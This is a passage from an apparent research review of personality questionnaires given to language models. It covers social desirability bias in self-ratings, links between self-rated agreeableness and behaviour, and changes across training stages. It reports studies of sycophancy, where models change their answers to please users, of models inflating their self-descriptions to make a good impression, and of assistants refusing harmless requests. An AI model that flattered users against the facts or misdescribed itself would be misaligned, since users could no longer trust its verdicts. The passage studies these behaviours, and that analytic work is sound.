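An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements, each covering two different traits, to make the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible. The largest difference was 0.18 on the nine-point scale, and the average was 0.03. One pair joins "Accept people as they are" (agreeableness) with "Enjoy hearing new ideas" (openness), which both have a desirability of 8.75. Other pairs join unflattering statements, such as "Contradict others" (3.23) and "Am not interested in abstract ideas" (3.17). The model answers on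 a seven-point scale, from 1 if the left statement is much more accurate to 7 if the right one is.

To measure the bias, Okada and colleagues had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. For each persona, a model rated the 60 statements separately and also compared them in 30 pairs. It did both twice, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to give a really good impression. Since the persona and the statements stay the same, the difference between the answers under the two instructions measures how much each format lets the model inflate them.

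Simply counting the choices would not give usable scores. Every choice for one trait is a choice against another, so all respondents would end up with the same total. Okada and colleagues instead used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the respondents' traits and the properties of the statements together. Each respondent has a score θ on each trait, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each statement has a weight *a*, which is large if the answer depends strongly on the trait and negative if the statement is reversed. The comparison depends on the difference between the two statements:

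η = (*a*(right) × θ(right) − *a*(left) × θ(left)) ÷ √2

probability of answering *k* or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(η − κ))

The statistical model also estimates κ, a threshold for that answer. Suppose both statements in the first pair have a weight of 1, with "Accept people as they are" on the left. For a persona with an agreeableness of 1 and an openness of −0.5, η is (−0.5 − 1) ÷ √2, or about −1.1, so the answer will probably favor the left statement. The calculation for separate ratings is the same, but with *a* × θ for the single statement in place of η.

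The last step is to subtract each persona's "honest" score from its "good impression" score, average the 50 differences and divide by their standard deviation. Reversing the sign for neuroticism ensures that a positive number always means a more desirable profile. These units differ from the human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues used, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

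All nine models shifted toward the desirable end on all five traits with separate ratings, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant, compared with only 4 of 45 with matched pairs. The average shift was mostly above 0.5 with separate ratings and typically below 0.5 with pairs, although some models kept a noticeable bias. Scores estimated from the pairs still followed the personas' assigned profiles, mostly with correlations of at least 0.5, but less closely than the ratings did. Some of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

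Agreeableness and openness account for 18 of the 45 results, so at least 14 of those 18 were no longer significant. But these results concern how well models can fake the two traits on request. The study gives no scores for a model's default persona, the character it shows when it hasn't been asked to play another. Okada and colleagues left it out on purpose because, without a known profile to recover, a format could appear to remove the bias just by pushing every score toward the average.

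Giving the same pairs to an ordinary assistant would not settle the question, because in all 30 pairs either both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. With equal weights, an assistant that really is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both agreeableness and openness would have an η of (1.5 − 1.5) ÷ √2 = 0 on the first pair, the same as someone who is average on both. Unequal weights preserve some information about the overall level, but probably not much. The format can show whether an assistant is more agreeable than open, but it is poorly suited to showing whether the assistant is unusually high on both. It would obscure high levels of both traits almost as much when they are real as when they are faked.

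The evidence on how high the scores would be without the bias is therefore indirect. It is stronger for agreeableness, which stayed above the midpoint when GPT-4 saw one statement at a time and above the human average when researchers reworded the BFI. Openness did not reliably stay above the midpoint in the first test or the human average in the second.

### Where the bias itself comes from

Even if social desirability bias explained the whole profile, the bias itself would still need explaining. Something must have made flattering answers more probable than modest ones, and that may well be training. In *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Johannes Eichstaedt, who co-wrote the batch-size study, suggests that models saw this behaviour in their training data and that reinforcement learning from human feedback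 then encouraged it. He adds that nobody trained them to answer personality surveys in a particular way. Salecha says in the same interview that it is hard to tie the bias to one phase of training.

Okada and colleagues find the bias unsurprising in models that developers have trained to be helpful and inoffensive. They compare it to sycophancy, except that the answers suit people in general rather than a particular user. On this view, the questionnaire measures a real disposition, though perhaps not the one the scale is named after.

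The bias may equally have been inherited from pretraining text, since people also flatter themselves on questionnaires. Both explanations fit the larger bias in newer models, which may have had more preference training but may also be better at recognising a test. Running the batch-size experiment on checkpoints from before and after each training stage would help separate the two explanations. The experiment would need adapting for base models, which Gupta and colleagues found tend to continue a questionnaire with more questions instead of answering it.

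The argument that the bias is itself a disposition works better for agreeableness than for openness. Telling people what they would like to hear is close to being accommodating, which is part of agreeableness, so a model that does this on a questionnaire shows a little of the trait. But a model that claims to get excited by new ideas because it sounds good shows no curiosity by doing so.

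## Whether the traits appear in behaviour

A high agreeableness score might reflect how a model treats people or only how it answers questionnaires. If the trait appears only in questionnaires, there is much less to explain than if it shapes every conversation.

Researchers can test whether higher self-ratings go with kinder behaviour, either across models or across repeated runs of one model. They can also compare the models' average behaviour with people's. Most studies take the first approach, although the second is closer to the question of why assistants score higher than people. If every assistant were equally kind and rated itself equally kind, the first approach would show no correlation even though the scores were accurate.

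### Kindness, politeness and sycophancy

Suppose a user has written a twenty-minute wedding speech, thinks the length is perfect and asks whether the assistant agrees. A merely polite reply would be "Thank you for sharing your speech. I'm afraid twenty minutes is too long." An agreeable reply would be "Guests will start to lose focus after eight minutes, and it would be a shame if they missed the story about your sister. Shall we shorten the speech together?" A sycophantic reply would be "Yes, twenty minutes is perfect."

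The polite and agreeable replies contain the same verdict. Politeness concerns the wording, while agreeableness also means making an effort to serve the user's interests. In the sycophantic reply, the assistant changes the verdict to please the user. To detect sycophancy, a researcher therefore needs to know what the assistant would have answered if the user had given no opinion, or the opposite one. The BFI doesn't help much with this. For example, its reversed statement "Is sometimes rude to others" is untrue of all three assistants, so all three would score the same on it.

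### Self-ratings and behaviour in the same models

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires (the BFI and one on self-regulation) and five measures of behaviour adapted from psychology. The models ranged in size from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last two columns show the results expected from research on people.

| Measure | What the model does | Agreeable people | Open people |
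|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card costs points and ends the game | Less | More |
| Social bias | Assigns words such as "love" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Less | Less |
| Overconfidence | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence | Less | Less |
| Inconsistency | Rates its confidence in the same answer again | Less | Less |
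| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user takes the opposite side | More | Less |

About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, which is more than chance would normally produce. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The self-ratings were therefore related to behaviour, but a high score on a trait did not reliably indicate the behaviour associated with that trait in people.

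Self-rated agreeableness matched behaviour better than the other traits did. Twelve models and five measures give 60 possible links, and the reported percentages imply that 16 were significant, 12 of them in the same direction as in humans. If both directions were equally likely, 12 or more of the 16 would match the human direction about 4% of the time, so there may be a real link, but the 16 results aren't independent because the same models recur. For openness, 19 links were significant and only 8 matched the human direction. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models and less in the small ones, and both effects were significant.

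This design makes a real connection hard to detect. The runs of each model differed only in randomness and in the system prompt, which was always bland and sometimes empty. Neither was meant to change the model's personality, so its self-ratings had little room to vary. The analysis tests whether Llama, for example, is more sycophantic on runs where it rates itself as slightly more agreeable, so it can't show whether Llama is kinder than the average person.

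In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried a more precise questionnaire. Broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the team also asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions toward the exact behaviour in the test, such as whether they intended to turn cards over carefully in a card game. The team put the questions and the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones.

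| Behaviour | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Unbiased word-sorting | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five did not predict any of the behaviours under either arrangement. The strongest correlation was 0.07, although the pooled sample of about 54 observations from each of 11 models was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.20, the size found in people.

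The link collapsed for sycophancy because the models' behaviour was not stable between the two arrangements (a correlation of −0.02), although their stated intentions were fairly stable (0.59). In Qwen 235B the correlation for behaviour was −0.96, so the settings in which it gave way most in one arrangement were those in which it gave way least in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions changed the behaviour, because a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it. Some of what looks like sycophantic character may therefore depend on what the model has just read. A model could still have a stable average level of sycophancy, since these correlations measure only the variation around that average. Two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear overall link between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations.

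Comparing different models avoids the problem of small differences within one model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* does this with 300 new items about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers formed five scales. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the five characteristics those scales measure.

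Self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average. The correlation was −0.10 for deference (staying within the request and withholding one's own judgement) and 0.18 for responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request). With only 25 models, the estimates for single scales are imprecise, and a moderate correlation for responsiveness remains possible. But the upper limit for the average correlation is 0.18, and the ratings weren't just noise, since human raters and AI judges agreed at 0.51.

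For responsiveness, the ratings from those AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) correlated with the models' self-reports at 0.53, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. A researcher who checked the self-reports only against AI judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. Models may describe themselves and rate each other's replies based on a similar idea of what a good assistant is like.

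### Playing an agreeable character

A prompt can change self-ratings far more than random variation does. Han and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", then repeated the BFI and the sycophancy test. They measured the effect by how well a score predicts whether the model had received such a prompt. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a score multiplies the odds that the prompt was present by e^β.

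In the headline results, β was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness, so the odds rose about 52-fold, and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67), so the odds barely changed. Across three ways of wording the prompt, β for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the highest value was statistically significant. The persona may therefore have had a small effect on sycophancy under some wordings, but it was much smaller than the effect on the questionnaire.

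Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They had 13 open models, each with at most 20 billion weights, play 275 characters, such as a therapist for victims of abuse and a private equity partner who strips companies of their assets. Each model rated every character on 40 statements about agreeableness. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement, such as "don't you agree?". They scored agreement as 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement as 0.5, and disagreement as 0.

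In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table splits the characters at the median agreeableness score and gives each group's average sycophancy score as a percentage. It covers four of those nine models and one that did not show the pattern.

| Model | No character | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
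|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 24.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (exception) | 39 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

The correlations are high, but the differences are small, between 2 and 8 percentage points in the nine models. Averaging over thousands of opinions removes most of the random variation, so even a slight difference between characters is easy to see. In their abstract, Shah and colleagues report a largest effect of 2.33 standard deviations, for SmolLM3 3B, but in their results that model's effect is 0.46 and no model's exceeds 1.28.

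The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable character with the ordinary assistant, while Shah and colleagues found their correlation by comparing characters with one another. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with users less than the same model did without a character. If Shah and colleagues had made only Han and colleagues' comparison, they would have found that agreeable characters reduce sycophancy.

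They also measured different things. In the test with moral dilemmas, the model first answers alone, so a change of answer shows the user's influence. Shah and colleagues had no first answer to compare with. A therapist character who agrees that schools should abolish grades may be giving way to the user or may hold that view already. The closing question can also lead a model to say yes for reasons other than pleasing the user, a problem that earlier tests of agreement bias also had. Shah and colleagues showed that models make agreeable characters slightly more likely to agree, but not how much of that increase is sycophancy.

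### Cooperation, fairness and obedience

Games replace the user's approval with points or money. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Sakai and colleagues used the standard payoffs, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each played 100 ten-round games against each of five fixed strategies.

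The three models had almost identical agreeableness scores, but they played differently. When the prompt didn't mention personality, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated fairly often even with an opponent that always defected, while GPT-4o was more cautious. GPT-5 cooperated much less than GPT-4o with an opponent that moved at random, and it often defected in the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Against a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, defecting only in the last of ten rounds earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Sakai and colleagues ran no statistical tests between models. Still, since the models played so differently with nearly the same scores, the agreeableness score probably doesn't measure what governs their play.

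The researchers then told each model its own BFI scores and had it play again. Cooperation rose in all three models, though it should have changed little if the disposition behind the scores had already been guiding their play. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that exploited them, and GPT-5 came close to 100% cooperation with the three strategies that cooperate or reciprocate. But no model received an average person's scores for comparison, so any mention of personality might have had a similar effect.

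Lowering the stated agreeableness to 1 while leaving the other scores unchanged stopped the two newer models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, from cooperating at all, whatever the opponent did. No other trait had an effect that large. Sakai and colleagues argue that the models weren't merely complying with the prompt, because they adjusted their play to the opponent. The models did so in most conditions, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not in this one, and their behaviour here looks a good deal like following an instruction to be disagreeable.

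*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) separates kindness from compliance. It prompted models with different levels of a trait and put them in two classic experiments. In one, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Models prompted to be agreeable accepted more unfair offers, as agreeable people do, though acceptance seldom rose with every step up in the trait.

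In the Milgram experiment, an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. More agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, presumably because refusing means defying the experimenter, but more agreeable models gave weaker ones. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher stopped.

| Model | Least agreeable | No personality given | Most agreeable |
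|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treat agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the teacher is. If so, "agreeable" means kind to the victim rather than obedient to authority, and a high score on the trait doesn't show that a model will do as it is told.

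In the no-personality column, the teacher behaved much more like the least agreeable version than the most agreeable one in all three models. The models were continuing a story about a character called "The Teacher" rather than acting as themselves, so this isn't a direct test of the default persona. But the result shows that a model can describe itself as very kind and still not write kindness into a character unless asked to.

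### Openness in what models produce

The behavioural evidence for openness is weaker. In the ultimatum game, open people accept more unfair offers, but every model that Zakazov and colleagues tested rejected more of them when prompted to be open. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing a model's openness score had limited and inconsistent effects. Neither game gives a player much opportunity to be curious or imaginative, so these results are better evidence of how models interpret the word "open" than of whether they are open.

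One result gives modest evidence that openness appears in behaviour. When Han and colleagues pooled their 12 models, higher self-rated openness went with less bias and less sycophancy, as it does in people. But in individual models, most of the significant links between openness and behaviour were the opposite of those found in people.

Ratings of ordinary replies come closer to measuring openness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a boldness scale, which covers being original, confident and opinionated. Models' descriptions of their own boldness barely correlated with human ratings (0.10), although human raters and AI judges agreed reasonably well about which models were bold (0.55). The 0.10 figure is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.47. Boldness also combines originality with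 confidence, and a model can be confident without being original.

Variety of output would be a better test of imagination. A researcher could ask a model for the opening of a story a hundred times and sort the results by idea. If *p* is the share of openings that use a given idea, the chance that two randomly chosen openings share an idea is the sum of the *p*² values. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of ideas. A model that uses one idea 70% of the time, another 20% and a third 10% has an effective number of 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 1.9. Ten equally common ideas would give 10. To measure how alike two models are, the researcher could multiply their shares for each idea and add the products. The total is the chance that an opening from one model shares an idea with an opening from the other.

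Even this measure can mislead. Raising the temperature increases variety without making a model more imaginative, and a model could produce the same brilliant opening every time. A low score would also mean something different for a model than for a person, because the model writes each opening in a separate session with no memory of the others, and people aren't tested that way.

The measure would be most useful for comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training. Raters may well like both a familiar kind of story and an assistant that calls itself curious. If so, this training would raise the openness score while narrowing the range of what the model writes, which would be strong evidence that the score reflects self-description. Neither the games nor the rating study measured variety this way.

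### What an account of origins has to explain

An explanation of agreeableness has to cover more than questionnaire answers. Models can act like a kind character when prompted, sometimes to an extreme degree, so we also need to explain where their knowledge of such characters comes from and why the assistant describes itself as one. Whatever raises the score may not be what makes assistants give way to users. Sycophancy and self-rated agreeableness were correlated in opposite directions in large and small models, and sycophancy was often stronger in the plain assistant than in the agreeable characters the same model played. Sycophancy therefore needs its own explanation, even if it turns out to share a cause with the high scores.

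Correlations between self-ratings and behaviour can't show whether assistants are kinder than people in ordinary conversation. To test that, raters would have to judge replies from assistants and from people to the same requests, without knowing which were which. Until someone measures curiosity or variety in a comparable way, the evidence for high openness comes almost entirely from the models' self-reports, and explaining high openness may only require explaining those reports.

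## Models compared before and after post-training

If assistants score high on openness mostly because of how they describe themselves, it helps to know when in training those descriptions begin. Several research groups have put the same questions to base models and to the assistants made from them. The studies mostly agree that agreeableness scores rise after post-training, though not in every model, but their findings on openness conflict. These comparisons are informative only if the base models' answers are meaningful.

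### Self-ratings in six pairs of models

Han and colleagues collected 162 completed BFI questionnaires from their six base models and another 162 from the instruction-tuned versions. They used logistic regression to test which trait scores distinguish the two groups. As in their persona experiment, each increase of one standard deviation in a score multiplies the odds by e^β, here the odds that the answers came from a tuned model.

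| Trait | β | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 2.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.3 |

Suppose a completed questionnaire is equally likely to have come from a tuned or an untuned model. If its openness score were one standard deviation higher and nothing else changed, the probability that it came from a tuned model would rise to about 81% (odds of 4.4 to 1). The same increase in agreeableness would raise the probability to about 68%.

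Han and colleagues read the coefficients as differences of about 1.5 standard deviations in openness and 0.5 in agreeableness. That doesn't follow, because a logistic coefficient measures how well a score separates two groups, which is not the distance between their averages. The two are related in a simple way only in special cases. If the groups are equally large, their scores follow bell curves of the same width and the trait is the only predictor, then

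β = d ÷ (1 − d² ÷ 4)

where d is the gap between the averages, in standard deviations of all the scores together. A β of 1.48 then corresponds to a gap of about 1.1, and a β of 0.74 to about 0.66. Even these figures are only illustrations. The tuned models' scores varied less than the base models' did, so the curves were not equally wide, and when several correlated traits share a regression, each coefficient depends on which others are in it.

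The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The paper's plots of each model's average scores also show a tendency toward higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism after post-training. But the paper compares only six pairs of models, and repeating the questionnaire on each model doesn't increase that number.

### What a base model's answers are worth

A model can score higher on these traits after training simply because it has learned to answer questionnaires. A model that picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would average close to 3 on every BFI trait. By the human norms that Sakai and colleagues used, it would score about 1.5 standard deviations below the average person on openness and 0.9 below on agreeableness, but average on neuroticism.

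If post-training only taught this model to answer as an average person would, its openness would rise by almost a full point and its agreeableness by about two thirds of a point. Openness would then appear to change more, as it does in the regression. Neuroticism would stay the same, but it clearly fell in the tuned models, so learning to answer this way can't explain the whole shift toward a flattering profile. It could still explain a good part of the rise in openness and agreeableness.

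Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, developed a way to check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, some of them base models and some instruction-tuned. Each prompt gave a short biography, for example of someone who keeps a saltwater aquarium and is allergic to peanuts, told the model to respond in a way that fitted it, and ended with one statement and a rating scale. The researchers took the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. This works even with a base model that would otherwise continue the questionnaire with more questions, as Gupta and colleagues had found.

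Combining 50 biographies with different instructions and ways of presenting the scale gave 1,250 versions of each test. If a model's answers reflect a trait, a biography that raises its agreement with one kind statement should also raise its agreement with others. Cronbach's alpha, one of three measures of consistency in the study, captures this:

α = [k ÷ (k − 1)] × (1 − sum of the variances of the k answers ÷ variance of their total)

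The BFI has nine agreeableness statements. If the answers to each have a variance of 1 across the versions after reverse-scoring, and answers to different statements are uncorrelated, their total has a variance of 9, and α is (9 ÷ 8) × (1 − 9 ÷ 9) = 0. If every pair of answers instead correlates at 0.5, the total has a variance of 45, and α is (9 ÷ 8) × (1 − 9 ÷ 45) = 0.9.

To pass, a model had to answer consistently, and its agreeableness scores on a 300-statement questionnaire had to correlate with its agreeableness scores on the BFI, clearly more strongly than with its scores on the other BFI traits. The researchers also gave the models 11 tests of related characteristics and checked whether each trait correlated with them as it does in people.

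Serapio-García and colleagues found stronger evidence of reliability and validity in larger and instruction-tuned models. Comparing average scores before and after tuning may therefore mean comparing a fairly coherent self-description with answers that barely form one. But the test does not show that base models lack a character, because all the useful variation comes from the biographies, and a base model may follow an instruction to match a description less closely. A high α shows that a tuned model can play an assigned character consistently, but reveals little about its default persona.

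Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found that four of the five traits merged into one in language models, with correlations of at least 0.92. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions also suggests that post-training systematically shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. If the traits merge, higher scores on openness and agreeableness may both reflect a single change, which is that the model makes a better overall impression.

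If openness and agreeableness were correlated at 0.92 in the six pairs too, the uncertainty in each regression coefficient would be about 2.5 times as large as with unrelated traits, and the larger coefficient for openness would mean little. *Personality Without Persons?* also reports that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variation in scores, so a systematic shift may be small compared with the other sources of variation.

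### Choices in place of self-ratings

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called TRAIT. To avoid these problems, it presents a situation and asks what to do, instead of asking models about themselves. It has 1,000 questions for each of the Big Five traits and each of three antisocial traits.

The researchers started with 71 statements from two human questionnaires, one of them the BFI. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" might become a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. For each description, the researchers searched a large database of everyday situations for ones that fit, and GPT-4 turned five of them into scenarios. It then wrote four possible answers to each scenario, two typical of someone high on the trait and two typical of someone low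 on it.

In one openness question, the user is going to a country fair and asks how to make the most of it. Talking to the artists about their inspirations or joining a craft workshop counts as high openness, while going first to the food stalls everyone recommends or staying by the main stage counts as low. Two people trained in psychology judged whether answers to a sample of 200 questions were high or low, and they agreed with the intended labels 97.5% of the time.

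To score a model, Lee and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. They averaged the results over two arrangements of the answers so a preference for a particular letter would largely cancel out. The trait score is the percentage of questions on which the model's preferred answer indicates a high level of the trait. A model with no preference between high and low answers would score about 50. A score of 75 on agreeableness means the model chose an agreeable answer on three-quarters of the questions. This percentage can't be compared directly with a human average on the BFI.

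Scenarios also reduce refusals. When they could answer freely, eight tuned models refused about 54% of BFI statements, compared with 3% of TRAIT questions. Refusals can also change with training, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. With one prompt, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B refused 24 of the 44 BFI statements, and after preference training it refused 43. With another prompt, the number rose from 5 to 42. Under either prompt, the second checkpoint gave too few answers for a useful comparison of BFI scores.

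In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues found higher agreeableness in five post-trained models than in four base models (78.3 against 66.7) but lower openness (56.3 against 67.8). The groups weren't matched. The post-trained group included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude without their base models, while the base group included Llama 2 and Gemma without their tuned versions. The detailed results cover both versions of five models, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives averages over three prompts.

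| Model | Openness, base | Openness, tuned | Agreeableness, base | Agreeableness, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 56.7 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 66.5 | 70.4 | 58.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.2 | 60.4 | 53.2 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.9 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6 | 49.3 | 73.8 | 72.4 |

Agreeableness rose most in the models that started near 50%. The base versions of OLMo, Gemma and Llama 2 chose agreeable answers only slightly more often than disagreeable ones, and tuning raised their scores by 11 to 23 points. The base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral already chose agreeable answers more than 70% of the time. Tuning raised Llama 3 by 5 points and left Mistral about the same, though the tuned Mistral model comes from a slightly later release than the base model. All five tuned models scored within 10 points of one another, although the base models' scores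 had spanned more than 20 points.

Llama 3 and Mistral had most of their agreeableness before post-training, so it seems to come from pretraining. In the other three models, post-training may have increased kindness, or it may have made the model better at understanding the questions. Differences between prompts give some evidence for the latter. Gemma's base version scored 52, 74 and 49 on agreeableness under the three prompts, while its tuned version scored 71, 74 and 67, so post-training appears to have made no difference under the second prompt.

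A base model may also score high because multiple-choice questions look like an exam. Having been trained on many exams, it may choose the answer a teacher would mark as correct, which is often the considerate one. Lee and colleagues found that agreeableness scores correlated at more than 0.9 with results on some standard tests of ability, across a small set of base and tuned models. This would be expected if the scenarios partly measure skill at multiple choice, though newer and more capable models may also have had more training in kindness.

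On openness, the base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral scored around 70 or higher, well above 50, so their choices were not just noise. After post-training, their scores fell by 9, 17 and 21 points respectively, while those of OLMo and Gemma rose by about 5 and 4. The high openness that assistants report on questionnaires therefore doesn't carry over consistently to these choices.

Both kinds of test could be right. On the BFI, a model rates statements about itself, such as whether it is curious, so a model that tends to agree with statements will score high on openness for that reason alone. Most TRAIT questions are requests for advice, and an assistant trained to be useful may recommend the safe and practical option even if it describes itself as imaginative. The two studies also tested different models, which could explain part of the disagreement. Giving both tests to the same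 pairs of models would show how much.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

Comparing base models with finished assistants treats post-training as one step, but for two base models Lee and colleagues also tested the checkpoint after instruction tuning and before preference training. The finished assistants were Tulu 2, the Allen Institute's post-trained version of Llama 2 7B, and Zephyr, a post-trained Mistral 7B released through Hugging Face. Preference training for both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to favor the better answer in each compared pair. The scores are again averages over three prompts.

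| Trait and model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, Llama 2 to Tulu 2 | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Agreeableness, Mistral to Zephyr | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
| Openness, Llama 2 to Tulu 2 | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| Openness, Mistral to Zephyr | 70.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 |

In Tulu 2, the whole rise in agreeableness came with instruction tuning, when the model learned to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on comparisons between answers. Cadei and Internò had instead expected human feedback to produce the trait by acting as social approval. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta post-trained from the same base model, reached almost the same score (76.2). This similarity suggests that the rise came from something the two developers' recipes share, such as learning to give considerate replies to requests.

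Lee and colleagues conclude that preference training has only a marginal influence. That fits Tulu 2 but not Zephyr, whose agreeableness fell by 6.5 points and openness by 8.4 between the last two checkpoints. Both scores fell under all three prompts. With 1,000 questions per trait, the random error in a single score is about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Preference training made Zephyr's answers less agreeable, the opposite of what one would expect if the trait came from raters' approval.

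Neither case rules out a large effect of preference training in commercial assistants. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons is a lighter intervention than repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human ratings, and these are small models from 2023. But the results show that a model can score high on agreeableness without preference training, and that preference training does not always raise the score.

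To find what in the data might cause the changes, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on their own questions to label which trait a text shows and whether its level is high or low. They ran it on Tulu 2's instruction-tuning examples. The share of texts labelled low in openness was 31 percentage points larger than the share labelled high, and the model's openness fell. Agreeable texts outnumbered disagreeable ones by only 0.8 points, yet agreeableness rose by 23. For seven of the eight traits, the score moved in the direction of the more common label. In the preference data, the preferred and rejected answers were almost equally agreeable and equally open, which fits the small effect that data had on Tulu 2.

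This is suggestive, but the sizes don't match. In a wider comparison of several models, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between the imbalance in the training data and the average change in each trait. That figure excludes openness, which they treated as an outlier, and including it lowers the correlation to about 0.19. The classifier also often misidentifies traits. On 120 questionnaire statements it had not seen, it recognised the level 94% of the time but the right trait only 65% of the time. Much of an instruction dataset consists of dry factual or technical answers, and the classifier may have counted these as low in openness because no other label fit better. Correlations also can't show that the data caused the change. Testing that would take experiments that deliberately alter the data.

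### Chat format, midtraining and borrowed answers

Post-training also changes how a model treats its input. A finished assistant receives a questionnaire as a user's message, set off by special markers, and replies as the Assistant. A base model hasn't learned that role, so when it reads "I see myself as someone who...", it predicts how some unspecified writer would continue, and it treats a system prompt as ordinary text. Comparing the two models therefore means comparing the Assistant with a blend of possible writers, so the average score can rise even if the base model already associated assistants with kindness.

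A better design would test the base model twice, once with the bare question and once after a few sample exchanges between a user and an assistant. If the sample exchanges raised its agreeableness to the tuned model's level, the base model would already have had the character, and post-training would mainly have made it the default. If agreeableness stayed low, post-training would have had to add something. The sample exchanges should be dull, perhaps arithmetic or unit conversions, because a warm reply in them would supply the trait being tested. It would also help to give the tuned model the bare question without its chat markers.

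The choice of starting point also matters. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) gives an example of a comparison across several training stages, although it concerns emotions rather than personality. People and models rated 270 everyday scenarios, each tied to one of 15 emotions, on 17 questions, such as how pleasant the situation was. Models separated the emotions more sharply than people did. In a comparison of six Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, this pattern was already present after midtraining, the stage that follows the main pretraining run, and different kinds of post-training did not change it.

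Olmo 3's midtraining mix already contains assistant-like text, so if openness or agreeableness followed the same course, the trait would not necessarily have come from human writing. Only a checkpoint from before midtraining could separate the effects of the two sources. The released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B make this comparison possible, whereas the makers of many other open models release only the base model and the finished assistant.

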